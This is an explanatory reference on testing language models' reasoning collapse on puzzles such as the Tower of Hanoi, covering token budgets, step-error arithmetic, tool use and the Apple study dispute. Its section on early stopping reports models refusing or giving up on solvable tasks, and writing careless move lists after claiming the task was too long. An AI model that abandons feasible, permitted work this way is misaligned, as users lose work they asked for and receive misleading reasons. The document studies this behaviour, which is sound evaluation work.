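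The 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam are grouped into families, and a model that gets one question in a family right is more likely to get the others right. The questions therefore provide less information than 544 unrelated ones would. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals account for this by resampling whole families. Puzzle tests that use several similar puzzles at each size need the same adjustment.

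Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the scores do not describe simple questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes on these questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models. Faisal gives no human score for 16 correct answers in a row.

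The scoring rule can change the threshold size on an accuracy curve. The table below applies three rules to Model A (smooth decline) and Model B (collapse), the invented models from the first table of this reference. It assumes that the models' percentages are true success rates and that attempts are independent, and it sets the threshold at 50%.

| What counts as success | Model A's threshold | Model B's threshold |
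|---|---|---|
| At least one of four attempts is correct | more than 10 disks | 9 disks |
| A single attempt is correct | 8 disks | 8 disks |
| All four attempts are correct | 5 disks | 8 disks |

When the rule changes, Model A's threshold moves by more than five disks and Model B's by only one. In a collapse, there are few sizes at which the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so the choice of rule has little effect on the threshold. A threshold that moves a long way is a sign of a gradual decline.

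### Checks to run before looking for a cause

1. Run a solver on every puzzle and remove any that have no solution.
2. Give the checking program a correct solution and one with a deliberate mistake, and confirm that it accepts only the correct one.
3. Read the prompt alongside the checking program to make sure that they set the same goal and apply the rules in the same way.
4. Leave out any size whose solution appears in the prompt, and keep every other setting fixed as the size increases.
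5. Test each size around the drop, and a few well beyond it. It takes 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the 95% interval below 5%.
6. Work out what score guessing would earn at each size and mark it on the graph.
7. State how many attempts had to succeed and how many answers were discarded for being in the wrong format, then see whether the threshold moves under a different rule.

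## Checking whether the model ran out of room or stopped early

After confirming that the puzzles are solvable and the scoring is sound, a tester can check the length of the answer. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, and critics of the Apple study argued that the models failed because the answers were too long to write.

That complaint covers two claims. The first is that the answer doesn't fit in the output budget, so no model could have given it. The second is that the answer would fit, but the model breaks off or stops working carefully because so many moves remain. Comparing the answer's length with the budget can settle the first claim, but testing the second requires reading what the models wrote.

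### How many disks fit

Lawsen puts each move at about 10 tokens, so a list of moves for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N - 1) tokens. The models tested by Shojaee and colleagues also had to write out lists while reasoning, so the last column shows how many complete lists fit in the 64,000 tokens they were allowed.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
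| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

Solutions for at most 12 disks fit within the token limit, so the models were certain to fail on larger puzzles regardless of their ability. The first version of the Apple study went up to 20 disks, which would take more than 10 million tokens. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from the revised paper.

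The collapses came much earlier, at eight disks for Claude and nine for R1, where the budget had room for many complete move lists. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, count 8 tokens per move and put the hard limit at 13 disks. That is four or five disks above the failures in the Apple study, although they write that the two correspond. They also point out that reasoning takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles, but a 12-disk list still fits after 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

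The first version of Lawsen's comment reached a different answer because it assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, as 5 × (2^N - 1)^2 for N disks. Lawsen concluded that 64,000 tokens were enough for only seven or eight disks, which seemed to match the size at which accuracy collapsed.

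But the prompt didn't ask for that. The formula also puts an eight-disk answer at about 325,000 tokens, yet R1 solved some eight-disk towers with a budget a fifth that size. Seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens by the same formula, which is also over the budget, so the formula puts the limit below seven disks rather than at seven or eight.

Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, later said the comment was a joke and full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Marcus dismissed the comment for this reason and said the Apple result still looked basically correct. The corrected arithmetic supports Marcus on the hard token limit, since running out of tokens cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks. The corrected comment attributes those collapses to early stopping, which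 needs a separate check.

### Models that stop although the answer fits

The first evidence of early stopping came from people who read the models' answers. Lawsen cites a replication on Twitter in which a model broke off with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave some of the Apple prompts to DeepSeek-R1. The model calculated that ten disks needed 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all manually was "impossible", and looked for a shortcut instead. On smaller towers, its reasoning included complaints about the tedium, but it then worked through the moves. Goedecke argues that up to about eight disks the test therefore measures whether a model can follow the procedure, and beyond that whether it can find a shortcut.

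In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed incorrect moves without working them out. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, regularly refused to try in the chatbot app. Chan thinks this behavior also explains why the models used fewer thinking tokens on the largest puzzles.

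These anecdotes don't show how often models gave up. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models checked each response for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers then separated failures where the model gave up, claiming it lacked room, from failures where it tried and got the answer wrong.

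Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both refused almost all of the hardest problems. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early stopping was common in the models that made the Apple result famous, but most of the others usually failed while still attempting the problem.

Igbinedion and colleagues call the behaviour context anxiety and trace it partly to bad estimates of length. Models with context anxiety overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. This is a weak explanation for giving up, because a 12-disk list takes about 41,000 tokens and a 24% overestimate would raise that to only about 51,000. The researchers also asked for the estimates after the model had finished, so a model that had just declared the task too long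 may have given a number to match.

The training experiment is more informative. After further training on correct solutions in which the reasoning showed no sign of giving up, a model gave up less than half as often. Its accuracy also improved more than it did after training on all the correct solutions. A developer can therefore reduce early stopping without building a larger model. But a model that gives up on ten disks might also have failed if it had tried, so the 73% is not the share of failures that would have become successes if the model had kept going.

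### Where the first wrong move comes

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics by looking at where the answers first went wrong. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, around move 40 or 50 of 255. They concluded that context limits had not caused the errors.

A hard token limit can't explain a mistake around move 100. A hundred moves take about 1,000 tokens, so the model still has nearly all of its budget left for the rest of the list.

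The early mistakes are also evidence against the simplest kind of early stopping. A list that breaks off after 100 legal moves contains no wrong move and fails only because the tower never reaches the third peg. If most failures had been like this, there would have been few early mistakes to find.

But it doesn't rule out the behavior Chan saw, in which the model stopped working through the puzzle and wrote a careless list anyway. Such a list would contain an early mistake. The Apple study's format filter would also have kept these answers while discarding open refusals.

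The collapse at eight disks is harder to explain by early stopping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already collapsed at that size in the Apple study, but Chan reports that it stopped early only from nine disks. Unless it also stopped early at eight, something else caused the collapse, and the model began stopping early only on larger towers, where it was already failing.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks starts by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the complete ten-disk solution. Claude therefore failed on moves that it had got right in the smaller puzzle.

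A model that works less carefully when the task requires a longer list would behave like this. A model that makes mistakes at random might too. If it made one mistake every 70 moves on average, its first mistake would come by move 50 in about half of attempts and after move 100 in about a quarter. Chance is a reasonable explanation if the comparison is between single attempts, but a poor one if it is between averages over 25 attempts, which would vary much less.

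Mistakes and early stopping can also occur in the same answer. Srivastava and colleagues show a seven-disk attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, in which the first 22 moves were correct. Move 23 put a large disk on a smaller one, and the list ended at move 63 of 127 with a statement that all the disks had reached the third peg. The six-disk solution is also 63 moves long. A tester would classify this attempt as early stopping if they recorded only where the list ended, or as an error if they recorded only the first wrong move.

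### Asking for a few moves at a time

If length is the problem, splitting the answer over many requests should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached, repeating this until it solved the puzzle or failed. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

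No response in this test came close to the output budget. The model also used fewer tokens per request on the largest towers, even though it had to write the same small number of moves each time. The researchers concluded that output limits only partly explained the original failures.

The result is less decisive about whether splitting the task helps. The researchers did not report how Gemini did when it wrote the whole solution at once. Instead, they compared its results with those of Claude and R1, which they estimated by eye from the Apple graphs. Even with the list split, the model still needs 255 correct moves for eight disks, so small errors can add up just as before.

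Restarting partway through may even make each move harder. If a new request shows only the current position, the model has to work out the next move from the whole arrangement, because the position doesn't show whether the smallest disk moves next.

Pushkin and Abbé got a more encouraging result after putting the optimal strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, they had models write the whole solution in one response, write as many moves as they liked and continue in a new request, or write one move per request. The second method lets a model stop early without penalty. One move per request was generally the most reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could choose where to stop. So splitting the solution across requests can raise accuracy, at least when the model doesn't also have to find the strategy.

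Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns. Each received the other's latest moves and proposed the next few, and they shared a memory of what came before. The pair did worse than one model working in steps and began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but kept going back and forth between positions without reaching the goal. The dialogue itself seems to have caused much of the trouble, since the same model did better alone.

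Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) went further in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, where the model didn't have to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, made one move at a time by calling a program. The program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves. Accuracy collapsed at a smaller size than when the models wrote out the whole solution. The models again moved in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

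The researchers suggest that writing the whole solution at once may be easier because a model can reproduce a sequence from its training data. That would make the move-by-move version a different and harder test. The study is also small and reports only single runs. If that means one attempt per size, a failure is compatible with almost any success rate.

Su and colleagues repeat Lawsen's mistaken formula, but their results contradict it. They gave the models 30,000 tokens for towers of up to eight disks, and no response reached the limit. The models that wrote out their whole solutions still collapsed, which is further evidence against the hard limit as the explanation.

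### Asking for a program

Another way to shorten the answer is to ask for a computer program that prints the moves. Lawsen tried this with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens when written out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all had very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen describes the test as preliminary and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

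The number of trials is a smaller problem than the fact that writing the program doesn't get harder with more disks. The same few lines of code work for three disks and for 15, so a plot of accuracy against the number of disks would be flat.

The test does show that the models could produce a correct method for towers they could not solve move by move. Pushkin and Abbé take this as a sign that the models fail at execution (carrying out the steps) rather than planning (deciding which steps to take). Chan agrees, and adds that models can explain the method in detail when asked. But the method is famous, so a model could have memorised the program. A puzzle with unpublished rules would make the test stronger.

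### The dispute over tools

In ordinary use, a model with a code interpreter could write a program to solve the puzzle, run it and return the moves. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow this. They defend the decision in their revised paper by saying that they wanted to test whether a model can understand a problem and carry out logical steps, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand.

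They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. A model could likewise use a tool correctly without understanding the problem. They also question how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps itself could write complex code or coordinate several tools.

Khan and colleagues reply that banning tools makes the model transcribe thousands of steps that any sensible problem solver would hand to a computer. They call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an agentic gap. In their River Crossing trials, o4-mini without tools failed to solve the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved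 the same puzzle by having a program search the possible crossings.

Khan and colleagues then moved to 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty method, ran it and gave an invalid answer. Like GPT-4o, o4-mini started with a faulty method, but it tested the method with its own simulation, found the fault and switched to ferrying complete pairs, which worked.

The paper presents this as a puzzle far beyond the point of collapse. But with the larger boat, it is longer than the five-pair puzzle and no harder to plan. The fair comparison is between the five-pair puzzle with tools and without them, and it is based on a handful of chat sessions.

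The 20-pair trial is more useful as an answer to Shojaee and colleagues, who wrote that allowing tools would reveal nothing about a model's ability to understand a problem. Two models had the same tool, and only one detected that its method was wrong. The Chinese room argument has a similar weakness, because writing out 1,023 moves by a fixed procedure also means following rules without needing to understand them.

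Shojaee and colleagues have a stronger case when they distinguish knowing a program from being able to execute it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models scored close to zero when they could still see a successful program but could no longer run it.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Shojaee and colleagues report that models fail even when the prompt contains the algorithm, and Chan accepts that the models of 2025 could not reliably write out thousands of moves. They disagree about what this implies. Marcus asks whether language models on their own could ever reach general intelligence, while Chan asks why anyone should judge the model on its own when chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with a code interpreter.

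A collapse measured without tools may have little bearing on a forecast about a system that will have them. The unaided result matters more when the forecast concerns work that no one can hand over to a program. Khan and colleagues propose testing every model with and without tools, which would let a forecaster use whichever curve fits the case.

### How to tell the causes apart

The easiest check is to log why each response ended. Model providers usually return a code that shows whether the model finished on its own or reached the token limit. The tester should also record the position of the first wrong move and the length of the list, since any one of the three can be misleading on its own.

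Next, the tester can vary the budget. If the budget causes the collapse, the threshold size should rise by about one disk with each doubling. If the threshold stays at eight disks, the budget is not the cause.

The third step is to shorten the required output without changing the puzzle. A tester can drop the disk numbers from the Apple format, which are redundant because only the top disk on a peg can move. A tester can also ask for only the beginning of the solution. Raju and Netrapalli kept the tower at ten disks, gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. This design lengthens the required solution one move at a time, whereas adding a disk doubles its length.

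The same design could settle what happened with 10 and 12 disks. A tester would ask for only the first 100 moves, which are the same for both towers. If the model does equally well on both, the larger tower is no harder in itself, and the earlier mistakes probably came from the request for a longer list or from chance.

The table shows what to expect if a single cause is at work.

| Check | The answer doesn't fit | The model stops early | The model tries and makes mistakes |
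|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the response ended | Token limit | Model finished | Model finished |
| List of moves | Correct until the limit cuts it off | Missing, too short or written without working | Contains wrong moves despite careful working |
| Double the budget | Threshold rises by about one disk | Little change | Little change |
| Ask for the first 100 moves of 12 disks | High accuracy | High accuracy | Mistakes at about the same rate as before |

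The last step is to read the refusals and the reasoning that comes before any careless list of moves. Leaving out refusals can greatly change the measured accuracy. If a model refuses 20 of 25 attempts and solves four of the other five, its accuracy is 16% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are left out. The tester should report both figures, then run the same puzzles again with an instruction to write out every move. Goedecke found complaints in R1's output even with this instruction, so the tester should check that the model followed it before counting the new failures as genuine attempts.

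## Checking whether small errors at each step add up to the collapse

A model may use a correct method, have room for the whole answer and keep working to the end, yet fail because of one wrong step. In a long solution, at least one error is likely even if the chance of error at each step is small. A tester can calculate the accuracy curve that such errors would produce and compare it with the measured curve.

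### What a constant error rate predicts

*Step accuracy* is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. Suppose this probability, p, is the same at every step, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error makes the whole solution wrong. The model then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all M steps of a solution with probability p^M.

A model with step accuracy p succeeds half the time when the solution is M = ln 0.5 / ln p steps long, which follows from setting p^M equal to 0.5. At 99.9% step accuracy, that length is 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and stress how much small gains in step accuracy matter. Raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the 50% length about tenfold, to 6,931 steps.

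The table shows the accuracy that three different step accuracies would produce on the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0% | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

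Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the accuracy. The three columns follow the same curve, which shifts about 3.3 disks to the right with each tenfold cut in the error rate.

The assumption that one error ruins the solution is slightly too strict for the Apple study, where a model could make a legal but useless move and still recover.

### How narrow the fall can be

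The formula also limits how suddenly accuracy can fall. Accuracy is 90% at a length of ln 0.9 / ln p and 10% at a length of ln 0.1 / ln p. Dividing the second length by the first cancels p and leaves ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, which is about 22. The solution therefore has to become about 22 times longer for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%, however accurate the model is at each step.

How steep the fall looks on a graph depends on how fast the solution grows with problem size. In the Tower of Hanoi, adding about 4.5 disks makes the solution 22 times longer, so the fall looks fairly steep. In Checkers Jumping, the solution length grows roughly with the square of the number of pieces, so the same fall takes nearly five times as many pieces. If the length is proportional to the size, as it roughly is in Blocks World, a model that solves 90% of puzzles with 5 blocks would still solve 10% of those with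 about 110.

Step accuracy may also vary between attempts, for example because the model sometimes picks a clumsier method. This variation spreads the fall in overall accuracy over a wider range of problem sizes. If half the attempts have a step accuracy of 99% and the other half 99.99%, overall accuracy falls from 86% at five disks to 33% at twelve. Variation between attempts therefore cannot explain a fall narrower than the formula predicts.

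If accuracy drops from 90% to 10% while the solution becomes much less than 22 times longer, either errors become more frequent as the task gets longer or something else is wrong. Model B, the invented model from the start of this reference, solves 96% of seven-disk towers. At a constant error rate per move, it would solve about 92% of eight-disk towers, but it solves only 16%.

### The Apple results against this baseline

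In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower nearly every time and the eight-disk tower almost never, although the eight-disk solution is only about eight times longer. Suppose the points on Shojaee and colleagues' graph represent 24 successes in 25 attempts at five disks and 1 in 25 at eight. A constant error rate per move that gives 96% success at five disks would give 71% at eight, rather than 4%.

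Claude's collapse is too sharp for a constant error rate, even allowing for sampling error. The constant step accuracy that best fits both results is about 99.2%, which gives success rates of 78% at five disks and 13% at eight. A model with that accuracy would solve at least 24 of 25 five-disk puzzles and at most 1 of 25 eight-disk puzzles in only about one test in 400. Claude's first mistakes on eight disks, around move 40 or 50, also came far earlier than expected from its five-disk results.

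DeepSeek-R1's collapse is less clear-cut. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and almost none with nine disks. A ninth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move would square the success rate, giving about 3%. The same error rate predicts 43% at seven disks and 81% at five, but 25 attempts per size are too few to detect a modest difference from those figures. In Blocks World, R1's decline from 44.1% at four blocks to near zero at 30 is no steeper than a constant error rate would predict.

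The collapses on River Crossing and Checkers Jumping need a different explanation. Most models already scored near zero on a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. To score below 10% on it through independent errors, a model would need a step accuracy below 81%. R1's failure on the 24-move version of Checkers Jumping would require a step accuracy below 91%. These error rates are high for models that could make dozens of correct moves in a row on the Tower of Hanoi.

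### Supplying the method and removing chance

Shojaee and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on accumulated errors. In the first, they added pseudocode for solving the puzzle to the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. This surprised the researchers, who had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one.

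For the Tower of Hanoi, the result makes it unlikely that the models failed because they didn't know the method. But we would also expect this result if small errors were adding up, because a model that already knows the method learns nothing new from the prompt and makes mistakes as often as before. The pseudocode is also awkward to follow by hand. It breaks each tower into smaller ones, so the model has to keep track of a chain of unfinished tasks.

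The Checkers Jumping pseudocode tries every possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. The model therefore still has to find the solution, and following the procedure literally could take far more steps than the solution itself, so the test doesn't isolate execution. Pushkin and Abbé give a better method for the same puzzle, a rule that identifies a correct move in any position that comes up.

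The second test removed chance from the model's choice of tokens. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Critics had suggested that over hundreds of moves, the random picks were bound to produce an error. When Shojaee and colleagues set R1's temperature to zero, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30.

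This rules out random picks as the main source of the errors, but not accumulated errors in general. The most probable token can still be wrong at some steps, and a longer solution has more such steps.

The test is also weaker than it looks, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. The study used one puzzle at each size, so 25 attempts amount to little more than one. Accuracy at each size will be close to either 0% or 100%, so the curve has to look like a collapse. A model that solves the eight-disk tower in 18.2% of attempts with random sampling will probably fail when it can give only one answer, so the earlier collapse at temperature zero is unsurprising.

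### Step accuracy that falls during the task

Sinha and colleagues tested execution more directly, with a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond what is in the prompt. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. In each turn, the tester names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

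They gave this task to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn had stayed constant, it would have been about 95% at most, well below its accuracy on the first turn. Measured accuracy on individual turns did fall as the task went on.

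The researchers considered two explanations. The conversation may have become too long for the model to handle well, or the model's earlier mistakes may have led it to make more, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Even with an entirely correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

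Self-conditioning matters a great deal in ordinary work, where people want a model to recover after a mistake. It explains much less of a collapse under all-or-nothing scoring, because the first mistake already makes the answer fail, whether or not it leads to more. A drop in step accuracy makes fully correct answers rarer only if it happens while every earlier step is correct. Reasoning models are a partial exception, since mistakes in their rough working could affect a final answer they haven't yet begun.

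However, the Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may make it less likely to continue an existing pattern. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each turn separately. In models that didn't reason, removing earlier turns from the history reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

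Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single response. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, whereas GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate is the same at every step, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. The comparison with puzzle moves is loose, because a model can add numbers in separate groups and combine the subtotals, but has to make puzzle moves in order.

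### Errors that cross a threshold

Two papers from 2026 replace the constant error rate with a formula in which long tasks are disproportionately hard. Raju and Netrapalli base theirs on *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step of a repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Each irrelevant token adds a small error, and the total error grows with the length of the task.

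If the total error is small, the model still writes the right token, because it has to choose from a fixed set and the right token is still the nearest one. Writing that token removes the error, much as rounding does. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold, so accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls quickly as tasks get longer.

The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, r and q. The first measures the amount of noise, and the second is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. The paper's version uses the incomplete gamma function. Equivalently, the accuracy on a task of length c is the probability that the squares of q random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve add up to less than q / (r × c^2).

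The paper tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In one, the ten-disk task described earlier, c is the number of moves requested. The disks were numbered in random order so that a model could not copy a memorised solution, and the rule supplied to the model was based on binary numbers. The table gives the lengths at which accuracy reaches each level, calculated from the paper's fitted values of r and q.

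| Model | 90% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 24 moves | 37 moves | 71 moves |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 moves | 69 moves | 135 moves |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 moves | 130 moves | 262 moves |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the length roughly triples, whereas with a constant error rate the length would have to grow 22-fold. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula with independent errors fits their data poorly. They attribute this to the model using the same slightly wrong settings throughout an answer, which makes its errors at different steps related.

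They conclude that accumulated noise caused the collapse and that reasoning did not fail. The first claim is better supported than the second. The models had a rule for every move, so they didn't need to plan. But a good fit shows only that the curve has the right shape, and other causes could produce a similar one. The details of the formula are also uncertain. It assumes that errors at different places reinforce one another fully, but a version that treats them as unrelated fits equally well on average, with larger values of q that are harder to interpret.

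The formula failed completely on one task, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added two long numbers. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods as the numbers got longer. When they made it follow a fixed method, the formula fitted. So the shape of an accuracy curve can depend on whether the model keeps to one method, even on the same problem.

R1's results also depend heavily on the version of the puzzle. In the Apple study, it solved nearly a fifth of the towers that required 255 moves, but with randomly numbered disks, its success rate had already fallen to 50% at 37 moves. R1 may have memorised solutions to the standard puzzle, or the new numbering and the binary rule may have made each move harder.

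A better prompt can also reduce the noise. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first turning them into polynomials, which labels every digit with its place. According to the fitted formula, this raised the length at which its accuracy fell to 50% from about 8 digits to about 17. For the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt, that length was about 12 digits.

### Errors that grow with depth

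Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the error rate rises by a fixed amount with each step of a task. The sum of these rates over a whole solution therefore includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps. For GPT-4o, the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most about exp(-0.02m - 0.0005m^2).

The main test uses lists of 8, 12 or 16 items. The model has to turn one order into another by swapping neighbouring items, and a puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. If the error rate per swap had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50, so errors became more frequent in deeper puzzles.

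The effect is much weaker than the one Raju and Netrapalli found. The accuracy that the formula gives for GPT-4o falls from 90% to 10% as the number of steps rises from about 5 to 51, an 11-fold increase. Some of the extra steepness may also come from the puzzles, because keeping track of a longer list may be harder at every step. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so all the puzzles that need more have 12 or 16 items.

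Guo and colleagues call the depth at which accuracy crosses 50% the Deterministic Horizon. It was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and o3. They argue that the models' architecture sets this limit and that training cannot raise it much. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a separate text with the same main title, goes further and calls the limit "architectural, not trained".

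Guo and colleagues' argument has several weak points, most of which they acknowledge. If it were right, a forecaster could expect the collapse to persist until developers adopt a different kind of network.

The mathematical limit they derive is far too high to explain the collapse. By their estimate, attention in a model like GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, while keeping track of 16 items requires fewer than 2^45. They therefore argue that the capacity available at each step shrinks as the answer gets longer, but they say that rigorously linking this shrinkage to the limit is an open problem. They measured attention becoming more spread out during long answers, but this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors required by their formula. The rest would have to come from a quantity they did not measure.

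The formula for the horizon doesn't provide independent support, because the researchers chose its values to fit the same accuracy curves it is supposed to explain. It also describes the chance of getting every step right, whereas the researchers measured how often the model reached the correct final order.

The evidence about training comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Further training on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of depth 5, 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20, and 0.2 points at depth 45. This suggests that a modest amount of such training won't change a small model's horizon, but it doesn't show what more data, a larger model or reinforcement learning would do. The lack of a reinforcement learning test is important because the Qwen3 models behaved so differently in the running-total task when they reasoned.

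The horizon also varies between models with broadly similar architectures. It was 19 or 20 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. The highest was 31, for o3-mini, compared with 29 for o3, which Guo and colleagues describe as the larger model. They attribute o3-mini's higher horizon to the way it reasons. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and treat their horizons as lower bounds. Because the horizon rises with size, reasoning and effort, it describes particular models on a particular task, and forecasters have little reason to expect later models to stop at 31.

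### A million moves without an error

Even if step accuracy falls during a long answer, a system can avoid the problem by never asking the model for a long answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning.

If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, its chance of getting a million moves right in a row is effectively zero. Even a 50% chance would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million. The following procedure closed this gap.

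1. A program sends the model a new request for every move. It contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It sends the same request again until one reply has three more votes than any other.
5. It accepts that reply and uses the new position in the request for the next move.

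Voting makes the odds manageable. Suppose the model gives the right reply with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. For every sequence of votes in which the right reply wins by k, swapping the right and wrong replies gives a sequence in which the wrong reply wins by k. The first sequence is (p / (1 - p))^k times as likely as the second, so the right reply wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 - p)^k). For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the results are as follows.

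| Lead needed to win | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | effectively 0% |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote makes a wrong move about a thousand times rarer, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

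The calculation assumes that a model is no more likely to get a move wrong if it has already gotten that move wrong once. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. The full run had more repeated errors than chance would produce. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long or badly formatted replies removed many of the repeated errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

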